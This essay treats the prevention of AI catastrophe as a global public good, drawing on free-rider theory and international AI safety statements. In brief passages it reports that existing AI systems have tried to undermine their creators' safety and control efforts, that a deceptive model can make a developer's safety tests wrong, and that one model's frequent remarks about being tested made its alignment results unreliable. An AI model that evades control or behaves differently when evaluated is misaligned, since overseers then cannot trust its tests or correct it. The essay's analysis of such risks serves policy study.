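# Preventing AI Catastrophe as a Global Public Good: Defining the Shared Interest and Making It Politically Actionable

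## What a global public good is and why such goods go unsupplied

A catastrophic AI outcome is harm on a national or global scale that results from people losing control of AI systems or misusing them, for example to run cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A country that builds no advanced AI would still face both dangers. If someone used an AI model to design a contagious pathogen, it would spread as influenza does, whatever any one government did at home. Malicious software, or an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, would move over the same networks that carry payments and help run power grids. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025), a paper by sixteen researchers from Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, counts catastrophic incidents from uncontrolled AI systems among the "borderless risks that all humanity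 faces", along with the failure of infrastructure that depends on AI.

Preventing an AI catastrophe would benefit everyone, a point people dispute much less than how likely such a catastrophe is. Economists call this kind of benefit a global public good because it reaches people in all countries, nobody can shut anyone else out of it, and one country's enjoyment of it leaves just as much for the others. The last two properties also explain why such benefits tend to go unsupplied even where everybody wants them.

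### Two properties, four kinds of good

A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for others. It is non-excludable if its supplier has no practical way to keep anyone from benefiting from it. A good can have both properties, only one, or neither, which gives four kinds of good, and Blomquist and colleagues offer an international example of each.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
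|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common-pool good: fish in the ocean |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

A satellite network can serve one more country at almost no cost, but its owner can encrypt the signal and charge for access, so the network pays for itself. Nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a stable climate, so nobody can fund climate protection by charging for access.

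Paul Samuelson, who gave the theory its modern form in 1954, worked with non-rivalry alone. He defined a "collective consumption good" as one that each person can consume without subtracting from anyone else's consumption (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Public Goods*). In 1955 he expressed this in equations (reprinted in KEI's *Social Goods*). With a private good such as bread, the amounts that two people eat add up to the total (X₁ + X₂ = X). With national defence or an outdoor circus, each person consumes the total (X₁ = X and X₂ = X). The textbook pairing of non-rivalry with non-excludability came from his contemporary Richard Musgrave, according to Hammond's history of Samuelson's work on the subject, *The Economist as Social Physician*.

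Few real goods are that pure. Stephen Enke, an early critic whom Hammond quotes, pointed out that highways, hospitals and police protection all get worse for each user as others crowd in, and Samuelson conceded that most government services blend the two extremes. But Olson (1965) noted in *The Logic of Collective Action*, the classic study of why groups fail to pursue their shared interests, that goods are under-supplied even when extra users take a little away from the rest, and that a good can be fully public even if some people benefit from it more than others. The absence of catastrophe can therefore be a public good even though a catastrophe would hit some countries harder than others.

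### Ten countries and a bill of 10

Suppose ten countries can each spend 10 on a common protection, and each contribution gives every country, including the contributor, a benefit worth 3. If all ten contribute, each receives 30 and spends 10, so each gains 20. If one country stops contributing, it still receives 27 from the other nine contributions and spends nothing, so it gains 27 instead of 20.

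| Countries that pay | Net gain of a payer | Net gain of a non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | – |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A country that pays 10 gets back 3, so it ends up 7 worse off than if it had kept the money, whatever the other nine do. If every government reasons this way, no country pays and none gains anything, although each would have gained 20 if all ten had paid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever a contributor gives up more than it gets back but less than the whole group gains (here, 3 < 10 < 30). The 10 could also stand for a profit or a military advantage that the country gives up.

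Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. People can free-ride without ill will or disagreement over aims; Olson held that the result stands "even when there is unanimous agreement in a group about the common good". He argued that people who share an interest will act on it if the group is small or if they have some other reason to act, whereas political scientists of his day commonly assumed that the shared interest was enough.

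How much of the good ought the ten countries to have? Samuelson's answer was to add up what one more unit is worth to each of them, and to go on supplying units until that sum has fallen to the cost of the next one. In symbols, with MB for marginal benefit (the value of one more unit) and MC for marginal cost:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MB₁₀ = MC

Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, provided the taxes that pay for the good do not distort the economy. Each buyer of a private good compares the price with their own benefit, but for a public good everyone's benefits are added together because the same unit serves everybody.

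In the example above, each payment costs 10 and brings total benefits of 30, so all ten are worth making. More often, each further unit adds less than the one before. Suppose the first unit is worth 3 to each country and the value falls by 0.5 with each further unit. The total benefits to the ten countries are then 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5. If each unit costs 10, the right amount is five, because the fifth unit's benefit equals its cost and the sixth's is lower. A country that considers only its own benefit would buy none, because even the first unit costs 10 and is worth only 3 to it.

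The rule also requires knowing how much each country values the good, which governments have strong reason to hide. If a country's share of the cost rises with the value it reports, it will report a low value and hope that other countries report enough for the good to be supplied anyway. Samuelson saw this problem clearly. In Hammond's account, he could prove that a best amount exists and that neither markets nor voluntary contributions would find it, but he offered no workable alternative.

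### When someone pays anyway

Olson's theory also covers public goods that are supplied without a treaty. If one of the ten countries in the example is large and has more to lose, each payment might be worth 12 to it and still 3 to each of the others. That country will pay its 10 without being asked, because doing so leaves it 2 ahead. Olson calls a group with such a member "privileged".

Even this privileged group supplies too little. The nine small countries each receive 3 without paying and have no reason to contribute, so the group gets a tenth of what it could have. If all ten had paid, the large country would have gained 110 and each small one 20. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones in a footnote. He thought it might explain why large countries carry more than their share of the costs of NATO and the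 United Nations. The large country can't easily bargain for more. It can threaten to supply less unless the others contribute, but they know it would suffer most from carrying out the threat.

Ten equal countries make what Olson called an "intermediate" group. No member gains enough to pay for the good alone, but the group is small enough that each member notices what the others do. Such a group may or may not supply the good, and it needs at least some tacit coordination to do so. Cooperation is easier when countries deal with each other repeatedly. If the other nine would respond to a defection by ceasing to pay the next year, the defector would collect 27 once and nothing after that, instead of 20 every year. In a very large group, which Olson called "latent", this check disappears because no single member's contribution makes a noticeable difference. He credited David Hume with an early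 version of this argument, in which two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share but a thousand cannot, because each looks for a pretext to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

So the number of members matters less than whether they can notice one another's conduct, and Olson defined noticeability by the information that members actually have. Conduct is harder to notice when the shared good is preventing a catastrophe. A country that receives 27 where it expected 30 can tell that something is missing, but after a year without a disaster it cannot tell whether its partners kept their word or everyone was lucky.

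In Olson's account, latent groups act because of "selective incentives", which are penalties that fall only on those who do not contribute or rewards that go only to those who do. In the example, a country gains 7 by defecting, so the incentive must exceed 7. A fine of 8 on non-payers, or a side benefit of 8 for payers, makes paying the better choice for every country whatever the rest do. But someone has to run the scheme of fines or rewards, and that is also a public good.

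### Sum, minimum, maximum

So far we have assumed that contributions add up. In the 1980s the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that they often combine in other ways, and that the way they combine changes the incentive to free-ride. He distinguished three rules, under which supply equals the sum of all efforts, the smallest effort (the weakest-link rule), or the largest effort (the best-shot rule). *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to his original paper, writes the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ.

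Suppose four countries make efforts of 9, 9, 9 and 2. The rule for combining these efforts determines how much protection the countries have and whose extra effort would add to it.

| Rule | Supply | If the 2 becomes 3 | If one 9 becomes 10 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (aggregate effort) | 29 | 30 | 30 | Slowing climate change |
| Minimum (weakest link) | 2 | 3 | 2 | Eradicating polio |
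| Maximum (best shot) | 9 | 9 | 10 | Deflecting an asteroid |

*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) explains why countries supply some global public goods and neglect others, using examples including climate change, polio and asteroids. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so every country's cuts count toward the same total. Polio threatens every country as long as it survives in one, so the world's safety depends on the least thorough vaccination campaign. Diverting an asteroid takes only one successful mission.

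Suppose instead that each of the ten countries receives the full benefit of 30 only if all ten pay, as with polio, and nothing otherwise. A country that stops paying now goes from 20 to 0, rather than to 27, and the others fall to −10 because they have spent their money for nothing. Free-riding is no longer attractive, but two other problems arise. Each country will pay only if it trusts all nine others to pay, so doubt about a single partner can cause the whole arrangement to fail. Or one country may be too poor or too disorganised to do its part. The second problem is easier to fix: if the other nine split that country's bill, each gives up a little over 1 to secure a gain of 20.

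Now suppose that a single payment of 10 gives every country the full 30, as with the asteroid. Any of the ten would be better off paying alone than letting the asteroid hit, so this is a privileged group in which every member could be the benefactor. But the benefactor would net 20 and the others 30, so each would rather let another country pay. Olson considered this standoff and doubted that everyone would keep making the same mistake forever, but making it once would be enough to let the asteroid hit. If the cost were 50 instead of 10, no country would act alone, even though the benefits to all ten would total 300.

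Laboratory evidence agrees with the ranking. Theory predicts the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play all three versions, moving one after another, and found strong confirmation in each. They set out from the observation that people free-ride far less than the standard theory predicts, and proposed that some real situations may follow the weakest-link rule, where holding back does not pay. That softens Olson's pessimism without refuting it. Players in an experiment know which rule they are under, and what the others' efforts are worth to them. Governments have to argue about both. (For AI the answer may well differ from task to task.)

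Barrett gives a separate chapter to mutual restraint, meaning agreements on what states ought not to do. Like other contributions, restraint requires each state to give something up for a benefit that everyone shares. Between rivals it has a further difficulty, which Olson's discussion of cartels illustrates. In the ten-country example, a defector saves its own 10 and withholds 3 from each of the others, but takes nothing else from them. When firms limit output to keep prices up, however, a firm outside the agreement can expand and take the sales they gave up. Olson therefore argues that collusion in a market usually fails unless every firm takes part, whereas a lobbying group can tolerate some members who don't contribute. An agreement among rivals not to do something profitable or militarily useful can resemble the cartel more than the lobby, because the more the others hold back, the more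 one defector can take. How close the resemblance is depends on how much of the defector's gain comes at the expense of those who kept the agreement.

### The good and the means to it

Eradicating polio is a public good, but a dose of the vaccine is a private one because only one child can swallow it. The recipe for the vaccine is non-rival, but its owner can keep it secret or patent it, which makes it a club good while the secret or patent lasts. Preventing an AI catastrophe is likewise a public good. The means to it include research, technical standards and inspection, several of which are rival, excludable or both. For example, an inspector can't be at two data centres at once, and the inspector's employer can decide who reads the findings.

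Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the core good from the tools for supplying it. They class computing power, research money and specialist staff as both rival and excludable. They argue that knowledge from safety research spreads more freely because researchers in the field tend to publish, but that some of it is hard to separate from knowledge of how to make AI systems more capable. A government may therefore want to keep a safety technique to itself to protect its lead, even where sharing it would make everyone safer. Several international statements have called AI safety itself a global public good, which could refer to either the outcome or the tools.

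The difference matters because excludable means can serve as the selective incentives that Olson's theory calls for. A group of countries cannot withhold the absence of catastrophe from a free-rider, but it can withhold its testing methods, its computing power or a seat on its standards committee. If those are worth more than 7 to the free-rider, contributing becomes the better choice in the ten-country example. Hirshleifer's minimum rule limits this strategy, because where safety depends on the least careful party, denying that party the tools of safety endangers everyone. The threat of exclusion therefore works best for benefits that a country wants but that others do not need it to have.

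### Five questions for any proposal

A shared interest is politically actionable when a specific actor knows what to do, others can see whether it has done it, and it faces consequences if it hasn't. The statement that everyone would gain from avoiding an AI catastrophe specifies none of these. Proposals based on it range from sharing safety research to banning certain systems outright, and they can be compared by asking the same five questions of each.

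1. *What is the good?* It may be the outcome, or one of the means to it, or something else that its advocates value and have attached to the outcome.
2. *Who supplies it?* The sum rule points to everybody, the minimum rule to whoever is least able or least willing, and the maximum rule to one capable actor. A proposal can go wrong by applying to all countries what only two of them can do, or the reverse.
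3. *What is the first act asked for?* It should be something that a particular government or company could do, or visibly refuse to do, within a year or so. A goal for 2040 leaves every country free to agree and wait.
4. *How would anyone see a breach?* Olson's small groups hold together because members notice one another's conduct, and conduct inside a data centre is easy to miss.
5. *What does a defector lose?* In the ten-country example it loses nothing and gains 7.

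## The view that AI safety itself is a global public good

In September 2024, scientists and policy experts, most of them from China and the West, met for three days in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang had started the series the year before. The participants signed the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which asked governments to treat the safety of advanced AI as something every country needs and rivals can work on together.

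IDAIS lists more than thirty signatories. Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Others include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Xue Lan, who directs an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing; and two people from Singapore's public AI bodies. Tang Jie, who was chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Sam Bowman, who worked at the American developer Anthropic, also signed. None of the signatories could make commitments on behalf of the American or Chinese government.

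### From a global danger to a shared good

The signatories argued that AI is likely to match and then surpass human intelligence within decades, and may do so much sooner. They warned that if people lose control of such systems or use them maliciously, the result could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the science needed to control them does not yet exist. They concluded that because the danger is global, states should recognise safety as a global public good and govern the danger together.

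The last step holds for the outcome, but not automatically for the research findings, tests and inspections that help secure it. The dialogues' first statement, IDAIS (2023), had already called AI safety a global public good and added that developers and researchers should share advances widely. A government could accept that the outcome is a global public good and still reject this recommendation about the tools.

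In Venice, the signatories turned the recommendation into a request that states treat safety as "a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from their competition over AI capabilities. They made three proposals.

To prepare for emergencies, each state would first create an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. An international body would then bring these authorities together and see that each state adopted a minimum set of measures: a register of models, disclosure by their developers, and tripwires (pre-agreed warning signs that trigger a response). The authorities would also report incidents to one another and draw up a joint plan for severe ones.

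The **safety assurance framework** would put the burden of proof on the developer. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists had proposed red lines, things no AI system should ever do or make possible. The Venice framework adds early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and a state could require outside experts to approve the case before further training or release. After release, automatic checks would test whether the safety case's assumptions still held and safely shut the model down if someone ran it outside the conditions it was designed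 for.

Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay into global funds for **independent research on safety and verification**. One aim is to develop methods that would let a state check a developer's test results without learning the developer's secrets. States might later use similar methods to check each other's declarations about large training runs. The size of the funds differs between versions of the text. In the version in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, they would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024) reproduced a version that set the target at a third of that spending. The 2023 statement had called for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

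The goods in these proposals are supplied in different ways. Blomquist and colleagues apply the weakest-link rule to basic safety capacity and monitoring, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. They treat common standards for assessing safety as a sum of efforts, because developers may move to the country with the lightest rules unless most countries take part. A breakthrough in formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, would be a best-shot good, since one team could achieve it for everyone. A government that accepts the Venice argument therefore still has to decide whether to spend its next million on its own regulator or on the world's best research group, which may be abroad.

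### From Venice to Shanghai and London

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025, just before China's main annual AI conference. Its participants again asked developers for safety assurance. They also called for global red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards, and for research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai text, notes that much of this had appeared in earlier statements. The evidence was new. Earlier statements had placed the danger mostly in the future, but in Shanghai the scientists wrote that some existing systems had shown "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they gave case studies.

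This makes the third Venice proposal more urgent. A safety case rests largely on tests, and if a model can deceive its own developer, the developer may honestly report a test result that is wrong. Other countries would then have to worry about the developer's competence as well as its honesty.

The emphasis had moved again by the fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026. The participants asked states to recognise a "common threat" from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Their statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) carries in full, does not use the phrase "global public good". They expected criminals, terrorists and even lone individuals with few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and they gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. Rivals can agree more easily on a threat from third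 parties than on a general appeal to safety, because neither has to accuse the other of anything. This focus is also narrower, and the London signatories mentioned loss of control mainly as one of the future dangers.

It is hard to judge how much any of this has influenced governments. Zhang said after the Venice dialogue that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference when making policy, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). But Zhang is one of the founders and named no particular law or rule.

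### One phrase, several goods

Three other texts from 2024 used the phrase for something else. In July, authors from Chinese government and academic institutions released a report on AI safety as global public goods at the Shanghai conference. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the good in that report is the ability to govern AI, which includes safety, reliability and fairness.

The Manhattan Declaration followed on 22 September, after a meeting at UN headquarters in New York. It has 21 signatories and ten principles, according to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded. Informed Futures' *AI experts put forward the Manhattan Declaration* lists one of the principles as "Fostering AI as a global public good", which makes AI itself the good. Blomquist and colleagues see scientific knowledge as the declaration's main public good. The declaration's emphasis on shared research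 supports their reading, but the wording of that principle is broader.

The final report of the UN's advisory body on AI came out in the same month and described pooled scientific knowledge as a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues add standards, institutions and the capacity to develop AI to the report's list of goods.

| Text | The good | What its authors ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai report, July 2024 | The ability to govern AI | Coordination and policy learning across borders |
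| Venice statement, September 2024 | Safety, including the protocols and checks behind it | Emergency agreements, safety cases, verification research |
| Manhattan Declaration, September 2024 | AI itself and scientific understanding of it | Open and inclusive research on abilities and risks |
| UN advisory body's final report, September 2024 | Knowledge, standards and capacity | A scientific panel, a standards exchange, a capacity network and a global fund |

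The same people backed several of these texts. Bengio signed in Venice and again in Manhattan about two weeks later, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed in Venice while sitting on the UN body. They may well have seen the documents as parts of one programme. But making AI a global public good can conflict with making AI safety one. Publishing a powerful model for anyone to download serves the first aim and may set back the safety for which the Venice group argued. China's premier, Li Qiang, told the 2025 Shanghai conference that AI should be an international public good, according to Concordia AI, and said in the same speech that humanity should always control it. A government can endorse the phrase without having decided which aim takes priority.

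### Seven candidates

Blomquist and colleagues tried to resolve this by comparing seven possible goods, four drawn from the 2024 texts and three suggested by participants in a workshop that December. They gave reasons why each might be non-rival and non-excludable. If the two definitions are read strictly, some of the goods meet them better than others.

| Candidate good | Does one user leave less for others? | Can anyone shut others out? |
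|---|---|---|
| Safe and controllable AI systems | No | Not from the protection, but from the methods behind it |
| Scientific understanding of AI | No | Yes, until someone publishes it |
| The ability to govern AI | Know-how, no; trained staff, yes | Partly |
| Infrastructure for developing AI | Yes | Yes |
| Human agency | No | One state can protect only its own people, but a worldwide loss of control would spare nobody |
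| A commons of safety knowledge | Written findings, no; experts' time, yes | Yes, until someone publishes it |
| Beneficial AI systems | The model, no; the computers that run it, yes | Yes, unless the developer releases the model |

The differences are mostly in the last column. Blomquist and colleagues support the case for technical safety by noting that developers can share standards globally, and the case for scientific understanding by noting that anyone can have open access to it. Both points are true, but they show only that sharing is possible. A laboratory that finds a better way to test models can also sell it or keep it secret.

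**Development infrastructure**, which includes computing power, fails both tests. American export controls on advanced chips, for example, exist to exclude Chinese firms. Fairness may be a strong reason to give poorer countries more computing power, but that argument, discussed two sections later, doesn't depend on computing power being a public good.

The ability to govern AI is only partly a global public good. One country can copy another's rules without depriving the other of them, but it cannot copy the other's experienced inspectors. The benefits also vary by country. A competent regulator makes the whole world safer if its country hosts a leading AI developer, but protects mainly its own country if there is no AI industry there.

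**Human agency** means people's ability to make their own choices and keep control of the systems around them. Blomquist and colleagues treat it as one of the more promising framings because its loss would affect everyone, whatever they had contributed. That is true of a worldwide loss of control, but not of algorithmic discrimination, which they also place under this heading. A government can protect its own citizens from a biased hiring program while citizens elsewhere have no protection. Only preventing a catastrophic loss of agency is therefore a *global* public good, and this is close to the first candidate, safe and controllable AI.

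The last candidate is the AI model itself. A developer that charges for its model can exclude anyone who doesn't pay. If it releases the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back. Of everything on the list that people make, a released model comes closest to a pure public good. This is also why a dangerous one is hard to deal with, since the developer can exclude neither hospitals nor terrorists. Something can therefore be a public good in the economist's sense without the world being better off with more of it.

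### Why there is no "clean air"

Clean air helped make environmental protection a popular cause, and Blomquist and colleagues looked for something that could do the same for AI. They concluded that no single equivalent exists, because the public goods around AI come in three layers. The technical layer consists of safe systems and the tools for testing them, which people have to build and maintain, unlike the atmosphere. The second layer is scientific knowledge, though they leave open whether it is a public good in itself or a means to one. The third layer consists of institutions and agreed procedures.

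Clean air is what people want, what scientists measure, and what no one can keep from others. A parent in a polluted city can see the haze, compare today's particle count with last year's, and know that the neighbours breathe the same air. With AI, what people want differs from what researchers measure. People want to avoid a catastrophe, but they cannot see whether it is getting nearer or further away. Researchers measure how models perform on tests that most people have never heard of, and the tests' owners can restrict access to them.

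This is a more serious problem for campaigners than for the economic argument, since freedom from an AI catastrophe is still one good however many tools it takes to supply. Without that equivalent, campaigners have no simple answer to what should be done next. Unlike "clean the air", "make AI safe" leaves open whether a government should fund a laboratory, hire inspectors or stop a training run.

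### When safety work makes AI more capable

The main objection to this view is that safety research is often capability research too. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". For example, interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, may help a team spot deception and may also show it how to build a better model. Some safety measures also require advanced AI to carry them out.

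Competition can stop developers from sharing safety methods. Suppose developer A has found a method that its rival B lacks. If A shares it, each gains 4 because B's systems are less likely to cause a disaster. But the method also improves B's products, which moves 6 in profit or strategic advantage from A to B, so A loses 2 overall by sharing.

| | A | B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater safety | +4 | +4 | +8 |
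| Competitive advantage | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| Result of sharing | −2 | +10 | +8 |

Sharing would leave the two better off by 8 in total, but A will keep the method to itself. If the competitive loss were 1 instead of 6, A would have a net gain of 3 and would choose to share. The decision depends on whether the developer that holds the method benefits more from sharing than it loses competitively, and for entangled research the competitive loss is often larger.

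Secrecy can also be the right outcome. Suppose the method speeds up AI development in general, and the added danger lowers each side's payoff by 5. The total then falls from +8 to −2, and the world is better off if A keeps the method secret. The Venice signatories' call for cooperation on safety, separate from competition over capabilities, assumes that someone can tell safety research from capabilities research.

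A second difficulty is that developers can describe advances in capability as safety work, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing". The more public money there is for safety, the more developers stand to gain by doing this. A fund worth a third of the world's AI research spending would attract many projects presented as safety research, and officials would have to judge which ones really were, a question that experts find hard. Treating safety as a global public good could also reduce private spending on it, because a company that expects to give away its discoveries has less reason to pay for them.

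Blomquist and colleagues respond by dividing safety work into two kinds. They consider some of it separable from capabilities: tools that detect harmful output, testing protocols, incident response procedures, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. They consider other work tightly coupled to capabilities, including alignment research (making a system pursue the aims its developers intend), reliability improvements, and oversight methods that keep working as models grow more capable.

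The paper puts interpretability on both sides of the boundary. It uses interpretability as its example of entanglement, and some pages later lists interpretability tools among the things that researchers can credibly separate. Both can be right, since a program that flags suspicious activity inside a model differs from a theory of how models reason. So nobody can draw the line by field of research, and someone has to assess what a competitor could do with each finding.

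### What rivals can afford to share

The most developed attempt to identify the part of AI safety that can be shared is the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that scientists first drew up at a conference in Singapore in 2025. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated it after a second meeting in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. No government has to follow the list, but it shows what people inside competing companies are willing to call common ground.

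The central idea is the "area of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers can collaborate on at little risk to themselves. These are the cases in the calculation above with a competitive loss close to zero. Bengio and colleagues compare this work to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for the same customers. Their examples include standards for managing risk, methods for evaluating it, and some ways of verifying that others have kept their promises.

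Risk thresholds are a good example. A developer might announce how much help with biological weapons a model would have to give before the company declined to release it. A competitor reading this would learn nothing about how to build a better model, and the two companies would have a common measure to argue about. The same is true of a report on how an incident happened, provided the company can leave out its trade secrets.

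Companies also have a commercial reason to help each other avoid catastrophes, because an accident at one can reduce sales at the others. Bengio and colleagues point out that a few well-publicised incidents anywhere can make people around the world wary of a technology, and the London signatories recalled the damage the Chernobyl disaster did to the nuclear industry.

Some evidence suggests that the common ground extends to governments. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim, et al., 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in the original languages. It found at least moderate overlap in how the two countries describe every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need for users to know how a system works. The study is limited because about two-thirds of the documents were Chinese, the researchers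 did not formally measure how consistently they had classified the passages, and they collected the texts in April 2024, before President Trump rescinded the Biden executive order that supplied much of the American material. Governments that describe a risk in the same way may also still not trust each other enough to share tests for it.

The comparison with aviation is too favorable to AI in one respect, because AI has nothing comparable to the international system for certifying aircraft and airlines. Blomquist and colleagues trace how that system grew out of local and national concerns about aviation safety. Boeing and Airbus share information within it, which may be easy for them partly because each knows that the other has to meet similar standards.

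Tests are also unusual as shared goods because heavy use can make them useless. A published test is non-rival in principle, but once developers train their models to do well on it, it becomes less informative for everyone. Bengio and colleagues describe benchmarks that researchers introduce, improve, game and exhaust in turn. They also report a newer problem that sharing a test more widely would not fix. When the evaluation group Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

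For findings too sensitive to publish, Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the principle of a method while protecting its details. Earlier, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered bringing researchers together in one place, in an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with its own computing power and access to advanced models. They warned that companies might not give outsiders enough access to their models, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories building the most advanced systems. The loss of researchers could be the more serious problem if safety depends on the least careful developer and the project recruits from that developer's small safety team.

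The Venice view is therefore workable for part of the field. Rivals can easily share standards, thresholds, incident reports and many evaluations. Work on alignment and the oversight of very capable systems is harder to share, but it matters most for preventing the loss of control that worried the Venice signatories. Safety also depends on whether developers use the methods they have. Bengio and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. A safety technique can be available to everyone as a public good and still fail to prevent a catastrophe because few developers apply it.

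### The five questions

The Venice group defines the public good as an outcome, a world in which nobody loses control of advanced AI or uses it to cause a catastrophe. The scientists also include the tools for achieving that outcome and ask states to share them, which is a policy choice that needs its own defence.

National authorities and developers do most of the work of supplying AI safety, and a wider group contributes funding. Blomquist and colleagues point out that calling safety everyone's task may make the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems feel less responsible for them. The London signatories partly addressed this concern by naming the United States and China.

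The view's strong point is the *first act* it asks of governments, which is to create an authority that detects and responds to AI incidents within their borders. Any government can do this without signing a treaty or revealing secrets, and within a year or two outsiders can see whether the office exists and has staff. Asking a government to "recognize" safety as a global public good is much weaker, because a speech would be enough to meet the request.

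States could easily tell if a partner had not set up an authority or if a developer refused to let auditors in, but an unregistered training run would be harder to detect. The Venice signatories expected audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips to make comprehensive checks possible "eventually", and they wanted the research funds partly for that purpose. Until those methods exist, states could confirm that their partners had set up the right institutions but could not be sure what happened in their data centres.

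The signatories suggested denying defectors access to markets by making that access conditional on meeting global standards. This selective incentive would most affect developers in small countries who depend on customers abroad. It would affect American and Chinese developers less because they have large markets at home. Enforcing an effective penalty against either country would probably require the other's help.

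## National interest as a reason for restraint and as a reason to stay ahead

A government that cares only about its own citizens still has a reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, because they would be among the victims. People disagree about whether it should therefore hold back its own AI companies. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in training the most capable models is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The Trump administration also wants to protect Americans, but concludes that they are safest while American companies are ahead.

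### The footrace

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) makes the most fully developed case for a truce. It came out in March 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model about as good as OpenAI's o1. Goldstein and Salib saw r1 as a reason to stop racing, though many Americans took it as a reason to race harder.

In one thought experiment, the winner of a ten-mile footrace gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent with all ten miles to go, should probably run. Two runners who start level should also run if they have no other choice, but they would do much better to call the race off, because both would survive, though without the money.

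A little algebra shows why it matters how close the race is. Let p be a country's chance of winning, W what it gains by winning and L what it loses by losing, both measured against the present state of affairs. Racing is then worth pW − (1 − p)L and a truce is worth 0, so racing pays only if

p > L / (W + L)

If losing is four times as bad as winning is good, a country should prefer a truce to a race unless its chance of winning is above 80%, so it should take the truce when the odds are even. Goldstein and Salib add that a close race has the widest spread of likely outcomes, which gives any government that dislikes gambling with its survival another reason to avoid one. Under a truce, each country would give up its hope of dominance but could still get the economic growth, scientific progress and cures that advanced AI may bring, since neither has to beat the other to get those.

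A big lead is dangerous for the leader too. A country that expects to fall decisively behind its rival might attack first because it thinks it would be better off fighting now than later. And whoever first builds a very powerful military AI will be tempted to use it before the other side catches up.

The footrace argument gets weaker the further ahead a country is, or thinks it is. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. If each side believes it is winning, neither will see the odds as even, and a truce will be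 less attractive to both.

Goldstein and Salib consider another objection, that each extra step ahead may be worth more than the last. In their illustration, a country whose AI is 5% better than its rival's captures an extra 5% of world output, while one whose AI is 10% better captures an extra 20%, so the second five points of lead are worth three times as much as the first. That could happen if better AI speeds up the growth that pays for still better AI. They accept that a country already ahead would then have good reason to keep racing. But when two countries are level, they argue, the first steps are worth the least, and the other side can cancel them by matching the investment. This reply depends on each government being able to see what the other is doing, because a government that thought it could reach a 10% lead unnoticed would have a strong reason to try.

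### A danger that winning does not remove

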